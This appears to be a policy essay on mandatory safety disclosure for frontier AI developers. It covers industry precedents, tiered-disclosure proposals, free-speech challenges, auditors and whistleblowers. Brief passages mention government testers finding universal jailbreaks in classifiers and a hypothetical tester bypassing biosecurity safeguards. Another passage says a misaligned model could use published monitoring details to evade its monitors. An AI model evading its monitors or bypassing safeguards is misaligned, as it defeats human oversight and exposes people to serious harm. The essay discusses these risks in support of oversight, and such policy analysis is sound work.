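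Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the benefits to shareholders far exceeded the cost of complying. They couldn't tell how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders, who may have found it harder to enrich themselves. Their finding is good evidence against Stigler, and against the idea that companies already tell investors everything worth knowing. But a rise in share price doesn't show whether a company has become safer for anyone else.

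### Who reads all this?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider make the broadest case against mandatory disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that disclosure works only if legislators choose the right facts, companies explain them clearly, and people notice the explanation, read it, understand it and make a better decision because of it. In their view, people mostly don't do this, partly because each document is too long and partly because there are so many of them.

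Critics of mandatory disclosure say that simplifying the documents doesn't help much because the decisions are complicated. Legislators still like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends hardly anyone. When disclosure fails, they tend to require more of it and may neglect rules that would work better.

This argument fits a clinic with a long system card fairly well, but it is less convincing about mines and fracking. Few miners or residents are likely to have studied the filings, but fund managers, reporters and campaigners probably used the information, and their reactions affected companies. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticize disclosures meant to help ordinary people make their own choices, such as loan terms and medical consent forms, whereas a document for experts doesn't need many readers.

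*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives a more hopeful account. It describes a cycle in which users receive information when they are making a decision, in a form they can easily use, and choose differently because of it. The company then notices the change and improves. If any step fails, so does the policy. The book's model case was the Los Angeles restaurant cards, so its argument is weaker now that the illness finding no longer holds. But the mine-safety study fits the cycle well. Investors didn't use the regulator's website when deciding which shares to hold, so the website failed at the first step.

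### From mines to models

Frontier AI differs from these industries in who produces the information and who can check it.

| Field | Who produced the published facts? | Who could put pressure on the company? | Could outsiders count the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Government inspectors | Shareholders and fund managers | Yes |
| Fracking | Operators | Neighbours, newspapers and campaigners | Yes, by testing the water |
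| Toxic chemicals | Plants | Neighbours, newspapers and campaigners | Partly, with air monitors |
| Restaurants | Government inspectors | Diners | Only roughly |
| Heart surgery | State agencies, using hospital data | Patients and their doctors | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Mostly developers | Investors, customers, journalists and watchdogs | Some incidents, but not the risk of catastrophe |

The mine-safety finding applies to facts that are already public but scattered. Anthropic's safety record is spread across system cards, blog posts and a 335-page registration statement. If every developer had to publish a single list of its incidents in its annual report, it might change its behaviour even if each incident were already public. The law would have to drop the materiality test, as Congress did for mines. However, shareholders would still ignore any damage beyond what would bankrupt the company,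 a limit that mining injuries seldom reach.

The 13% fall in injuries may not also carry over to AI. Government inspectors visit an underground American mine at least four times a year and write the citations themselves, while an AI developer mostly writes its own record. The chemical inventory is therefore the closer precedent, and it shows that reported harm can fall faster than actual harm.

Restaurant grades are easy to use because every inspector in the county uses the same scale. AI developers run different tests that go out of date quickly, so a letter grade for models would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Events are easier to compare than test scores. Two developers may disagree about how to measure a model's ability to deceive, but both can report whether an agent accessed someone else's computer without permission.

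Because there are only a few frontier developers, one journalist could read every safety framework, which would be impossible with disclosures for 150,000 gas wells. But a business that distrusts the leading models has few alternatives, whereas a diner who sees a C grade in a restaurant's window can eat next door. Developers therefore have less to fear from customers' disapproval than restaurants do.

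The small number also makes it very hard to find out whether disclosure works. The mine study had thousands of mines to compare. In the restaurant research, Ho and colleagues found that serious food poisoning was too rare for even their improved methods to reliably detect a substantial effect. Suppose a disclosure law halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without one would rise from about 90% to 95%, so a decade without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about whether the law had worked.

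Researchers will therefore have to study warning signs such as break-ins and failed safeguards. Christensen and colleagues could check that injuries fell along with citations, but nobody can yet make an equivalent check for AI, so fewer minor incidents might not mean that the largest risks have fallen.

The fracking study suggests that the effect of disclosure depends on who is ready to use the information. Some groups can use what AI developers disclose, including specialist evaluators and watchdogs such as the Midas Project, which based its complaint against OpenAI on published documents. But evaluators who doubt a report on an unreleased model need the developer's permission to test it, while an environmental group that doubts a gas company can take its own sample from the stream.

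## What should be made public, what kept confidential, and who should check it?

A disclosure rule for AI has to specify who checks each fact as well as who receives it, because outsiders need permission to test an unreleased model.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting safety information by recipient. Information about how a developer builds and uses its models, such as training data and planned training runs, would go only to governments. Information about risks, incidents (including near misses) and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers. A developer would see its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own, which gives developers a reason to take part. The scheme would send nothing new to the public, customers or lenders. Three of the ten researchers who wrote the paper worked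 at Google DeepMind at the time.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes lighter requirements, with almost all disclosures made public. A large developer would publish its safety framework and a system card for each model, and certify that it was following the framework. Lying about this would be illegal. Anthropic wanted few detailed standards because testing methods go out of date within months. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months later, has much in common with this proposal.

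Newsom had also asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) name five subjects on which developers reveal too little: how they acquire data, manage risks, protect model weights, and test models before release, and what happens after release. They would often prioritize public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice a technology's harms before the government does. Companies that host models could provide some information about use, since the developer of an open-weight model often can't see what people do with it.

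Charnock and colleagues deal only with models that developers use internally. They want information in four categories: what the models can do, how the developer uses them, what safeguards it applies, and how it governs their use. They count a model as internal if it does privileged work, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can buy it too. Earlier definitions cover only models that nobody outside the company can use, so a developer could move a model out of scope by releasing it while its own staff kept using it in the same way.

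The developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. A system card comes out only with a release, so it could miss months of research by a model that never goes on sale. Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor for, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
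- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

By June 2026, Anthropic was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI is advancing too quickly for transparency alone to be enough. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that large developers test for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research), publish a risk report at least every six months, and give an independent evaluator access to their unredacted reports and best models. They would also have to report a theft of model weights even if it hurt nobody, which SB 53 does not require. Anthropic has an interest in rules that suit it, and it already publishes risk reports. But its proposal would expose it to fines that grow with its revenue, and possibly to orders blocking its models.

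| Proposal | The public gets | The government also gets | Who else gets more than the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues, 2024 | Nothing new | Everything in the scheme | Experts and participating developers, on risks and safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Frameworks, system cards and a self-certification | Nothing specified | Nobody |
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2025 | Most of the five subjects | Details unsuitable for publication | Credible auditors, in some cases |
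| Charnock and colleagues, 2026 | A summary on internal models | The sensitive details | Trusted evaluators |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Frameworks, system cards and risk reports | Incident reports and security documents | An independent evaluator |

None of these proposals gives lenders, insurers or ordinary customers a right to anything the public doesn't get.

### One test result, five recipients

Most of the proposals rely on tiered disclosure, which gives different recipients different amounts of detail about the same thing. A hypothetical test result shows how this could work.

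A developer wants to know whether its new model would help a novice make a dangerous virus. It asks 90 people without training in biology to write a plan, and experts judge whether each plan would work. Three of the 30 people who can use only the internet succeed (10%), compared with 12 of the 30 who use the model with its safeguards off (40%) and four of the 30 who use it with the safeguards on (13%). Later a tester finds a way round the safeguards, and the developer takes three weeks to fix it.

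| Recipient | What it receives | What the developer holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The three results, the size of each group, the release decision, and the fact that a tester found a bypass | The virus, the successful plans and the bypass method |
| Regulator | The full report, the bypass, and who approved the release over whose objections | Very little |
| Vetted evaluator | The model with its safeguards off, the test materials and the scoring | Nothing it needs, but it can't keep copies |
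| Other developers | The danger and the bypass, so they can check their own models | Training methods |
| Downstream provider | Which safeguards it must leave on, and whether customising the model weakens them | The dangerous details |

Kolt and colleagues' list for biological risks divides the information in a similar way. Experts and other developers would learn who took part in a test, how the developer ran it and how much the model improved on existing methods. Only governments would learn which biology papers were in the training data. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, a new way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a safeguard that rivals should copy, but it's also part of how the developer builds its product.

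The public tier is the hardest to get right. Anthropic's 2026 framework has a good test for it: readers should be able to "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone who has seen everything. Suppose the developer publishes only the 13% figure and calls the model safe. That summary would be accurate but would fail the test, because readers would think the model barely helps novices, while the evaluator would know that it quadruples their success rate once someone bypasses the safeguards.

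Readers also need to know the group sizes. If four of 30 people succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 31%, so the safeguards might be much less effective than they appear.

Attackers can learn from the published 40% figure that the safeguards are worth attacking, but they probably assumed so already. A downstream provider thinking of switching off a filter might not have realized how much the safeguards matter. The developer could reasonably take three weeks to fix the bypass before telling the public about it, but the regulator shouldn't have to wait that long.

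### Attackers, rivals and small firms

Security is the most serious reason to withhold details. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between the training that shapes a model's behaviour and the safeguards that catch violations. A developer can usually describe the training in public without helping attackers much, but a description of a monitoring system may reveal what it misses. A misaligned model could also use published details to evade its monitors.

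Keeping safeguards secret from everyone has a drawback too, because flaws may go unnoticed. Anthropic and OpenAI let government testers in Britain and the United States examine non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found several ways round them, including "universal jailbreaks", which work on a wide range of requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

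But each additional recipient gives hackers another place to steal the information from. A hacker who broke into a regulator's files could learn every developer's weaknesses at once. Kolt and colleagues put information security first among the qualities a government recipient needs, and Anthropic would require evaluators to protect a model in proportion to their access to it. So very few people should receive information like the bypass method, and regulators should collect it only if they can protect it.

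Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold a training method, but usually not a safety result. Developers can also describe sensitive information in less detail or release it later. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies summarize roughly how they divide their computing power, and wait a short time before telling the public how an internal model relates to the released ones.

xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013, California's law on training data, has tested the trade-secret objection a little. xAI argued that the law would expose its secrets and so take its property without compensation. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that the judge accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's claims too general. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. OpenAI's was short and vague, however, so complying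 may have been safe partly because the law gets companies to disclose so little.

Disclosure could also speed up the race between developers. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one developer revealed a sudden shift of computing power towards internal AI research, its rivals would feel they had to follow. Kolt and colleagues expect the opposite effect from safety reporting, because a developer that must report its test results gains less by rushing past them. Both could be right, because they are talking about different facts. Rivals have a reason to catch up when a developer discloses how much a model speeds up its research, but not when it discloses how many code changes a human reviews.

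So the racing objection justifies disclosing a few capability figures only to a regulator. The objection would be more persuasive if developers kept such figures confidential themselves, but Anthropic chose to reveal that its staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview.

Small firms are easier to protect, because legislators can exempt them. In 2025 Anthropic suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Its 2026 proposal covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a company that spends heavily on research but has no revenue, while SB 53's revenue test puts such a company under the lighter rules.

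A small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would still be exempt from the testing rules. Anthropic suggests that legislators may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do, but someone would then have to test a small company's model to determine whether the rules applied to it.

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of internal-use reports for the large developers to come at the start, when a company has to list all its internal models and set up a reporting process. They didn't estimate the amount.

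### Compelled speech

American developers have a constitutional objection that European ones lack. A law that makes a company publish something compels it to speak, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome of a challenge can depend on which of three tests a court applies:

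- **Strict scrutiny.** The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Laws rarely survive this test.
- **Intermediate scrutiny.** For commercial speech, the government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review.** A law can require purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

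xAI sued over AB 2013 in December 2025. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought the training-data summaries were probably commercial speech, because the public could use them to decide whether to use or rely on xAI's model instead of a competitor's, in reasoning that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces. But he chose the intermediate test over the lenient one, and warned that xAI might still win as the case developed.

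xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November.

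Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. A win for California would help those laws, but safety disclosures might still be harder to defend than training-data summaries because they require opinions as well as facts. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because it required businesses "to opine on" those risks. The court blocked it even though the reports were confidential and went to the attorney general on request.

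A developer that must assess whether its model could contribute to 50 deaths is arguably giving an opinion too. California could reply that the children's law was about harmful content, which is itself speech, while a virus test measures what a product can do. That reply seems strong, but Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have also struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the danger, and scientists disagree about catastrophic risks from AI too.

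Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments, and to tie each disclosure to a product that people use. In the virus example, "12 of 30 novices succeeded" is a fact and "the remaining risk is low" is a judgment. A cautious legislature could make the developer publish the fact and let readers draw their own conclusions. The advice is harder to follow for internal models because nobody buys them, so a court may not accept that reports about them help customers choose. If courts take that view, disclosure rules will be hardest to defend on constitutional grounds for internal models, which outsiders know least about.

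### Honest reports as evidence

Kolt and colleagues share the concern that lawsuits and disclosure duties could discourage developers from testing and reporting. They also expect developers to hesitate if their competitors don't have to be equally frank. A voluntary scheme could address this hesitation by having each company pay a deposit and recover it gradually by taking part in good faith. A law that binds every large developer is a simpler solution.

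They also suggest removing the developer's name from a report before sharing it with rivals and experts, while still giving the government the name. They concede that the tests themselves may reveal who the developer is. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers would often guess correctly.

The strongest protection proposed is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability arising from its reporting. This could get more information to people who can act on it, but it could also take evidence away from victims, who already struggle to learn what happened inside the company.

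A narrow safe harbour would reduce that conflict. American law has a similar protection for plane crash investigations. In a suit for damages, courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident, but victims can use its investigators' factual findings. An AI law could likewise keep a developer's statement that it "should have acted in June" out of court, while letting victims obtain the June logs. Under Anthropic's 2026 framework, complying with a federal regime would not by itself give companies immunity from state liability law. A law could follow that rule and still protect the report, as long as the developer remained liable for the harm.

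Even with a safe harbour, the law needs to require tests, as Anthropic's 2026 proposal would. A developer could still run an easy test, truthfully report the reassuring result and never learn how dangerous its model is, so somebody has to judge whether the test was good enough.

### Auditors that developers pay

Bommasani and colleagues argue that even honest developers need outside examiners. Outsiders are more numerous and varied than any company's staff, so they may notice dangers the developer never thought of.

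Developers usually choose and pay their own evaluators. An evaluator that earns $2 million a year from one developer, and hopes to sign up two more, has a reason to soften a damning report. Anthropic uses the term "evaluator shopping" for a related problem, in which developers look for the least demanding evaluator.

Readers should at least know the terms under which an evaluation was done. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how much time and access an evaluator had, whether the developer paid it, and what it couldn't publish. They cite an assessment of OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, but its contract prevented Epoch AI from revealing this until around the time OpenAI announced o3. Anyone comparing o3's score with other models' scores would have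 wanted to know this sooner.

Anthropic's 2026 framework suggests several remedies for evaluators' conflicts of interest. Evaluators would disclose their funding and shareholdings, and might have to wait before taking a job with a developer they had examined. A common fund could pay them. An agency could rate them on the rigour of their public reasoning and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign the highest-rated to developers.

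An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that such measures can work. Industrial plants there had always chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, the environmental regulator randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid the auditors from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

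Frontier AI has far fewer auditors than Gujarat had, so random assignment might mean choosing among three organisations. Long waiting periods before people can change jobs would shrink the pool further, because many of the people who can examine a frontier model either work for a developer or may want to. Anthropic favours using public money to help new evaluators start up, which seems necessary for the other remedies to work.

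The lack of settled standards for AI auditors is a harder problem. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that somebody else wrote. An AI auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework, as Illinois will require, even if that framework is lax. The auditor could instead judge whether the risk is acceptable, but two competent evaluators could disagree.

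Anthropic prefers the more ambitious kind, in which an evaluator would publish a review of each risk report. The review would cover the report's information, the quality of its analysis, whether its redactions were appropriate, and any disagreement with its main claims. Readers in California can't challenge redactions, so checking them would fill a gap. Until evaluators agree on standards, though, a lender should treat such a review as one expert's opinion, and might learn more from a second expert who disagreed than from a certificate.

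### Other people who could check

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months instead of examining a package of documents at the end. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with METR and three other organisations come close to this, since they include access to source code and the engineers responsible. Someone inside can notice that a team skipped a test, which an outside reader might never suspect. METR's earlier work for Anthropic had a similar advantage because it drew on internal documents, which the company had less chance to polish. But an evaluator who spends months with the staff may come to share their assumptions. A developer that grants access voluntarily can also end it, which a legal right of access would prevent.

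Government institutes don't need developers' fees, and they can use secret knowledge about weapons that no private evaluator should have. Anthropic suggests that a government body could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators. Such a body would have to pay enough to compete with developers for staff, and it would need protection from politicians who want to punish or favour a particular company. Anthropic proposes treating equally capable models consistently and allowing quick appeals to the courts.

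Employees can reveal information that nobody thought to ask for. Anthropic's 2025 proposal sought to help them by making it illegal for a developer to lie about its safety framework. An employee who reported such a lie would then be reporting a violation of the law, which existing whistleblower protections may already cover. The 2026 version would also protect contractors, whom California's law does not cover.

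A whistleblowing policy may look excellent and still fail in practice. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants companies to track how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and how satisfied reporters are. A low number of reports could mean that little goes wrong or that staff are afraid to report problems. If nearly all the reports are anonymous, fear is the more likely explanation.

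Penalties for false statements support all of these checks by making written answers more credible. Anthropic would scale the penalties with worldwide revenue, as the EU does. But a developer that barely looked can still truthfully say "we found no evidence of this danger", so penalties work best alongside a duty to test and an evaluator who can say that the test was too weak.

### Helping counterparties ask

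Some of these measures make private inquiry unnecessary. If the public can read a risk report every six months and an independent review of it, customers don't need to ask the same general questions. A regulator that receives incident reports, or a government institute that tests a model, inquires on behalf of everyone, including people who will never have a contract with the developer.

Other measures help counterparties ask for themselves, and the simplest is a standard format. Charnock and colleagues suggest that researchers study templates for reporting on internal models, and the idea would work for released models too. If every developer had to fill in the same table, a bank could quickly compare two developers and ask about any cell left empty. The format should keep the questions the same but allow the tests to change.

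Legislators could also require developers to answer questions about safety. The EU already gives downstream providers a right to some documentation, and a broader rule could let any lender, insurer or customer ask a large developer 20 questions set by a regulator. The developer would have to answer "yes", "no" or "we haven't checked", and would be penalized for a false answer. The third option would address the problem in Dye's model, because a developer could no longer hide a bad result by saying nothing.

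The developer would probably have to publish its answers. Otherwise every customer would have to ask separately, and a publicly traded developer could break securities rules by giving material information to only one investor. A duty to answer would then become a form of mandatory disclosure in which outsiders help choose the questions.

A developer's terms of use may forbid the tests that would reveal a fault, so an independent researcher who runs them risks losing access or being sued. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a safe harbour for third-party evaluators. This would let many more people investigate released models, but it wouldn't give them access to internal ones.

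Finally, legislators could limit confidentiality agreements. Banning them would probably backfire, since developers show counterparties sensitive documents only because the agreements exist. A narrower rule would let anyone report a serious danger to a regulator, even if they had signed a confidentiality agreement. The SEC already prohibits companies from using these agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Under a similar rule for AI, a bank that learned during a loan negotiation that a developer's model weights had been stolen could tell the regulator, but it still couldn't warn other banks.
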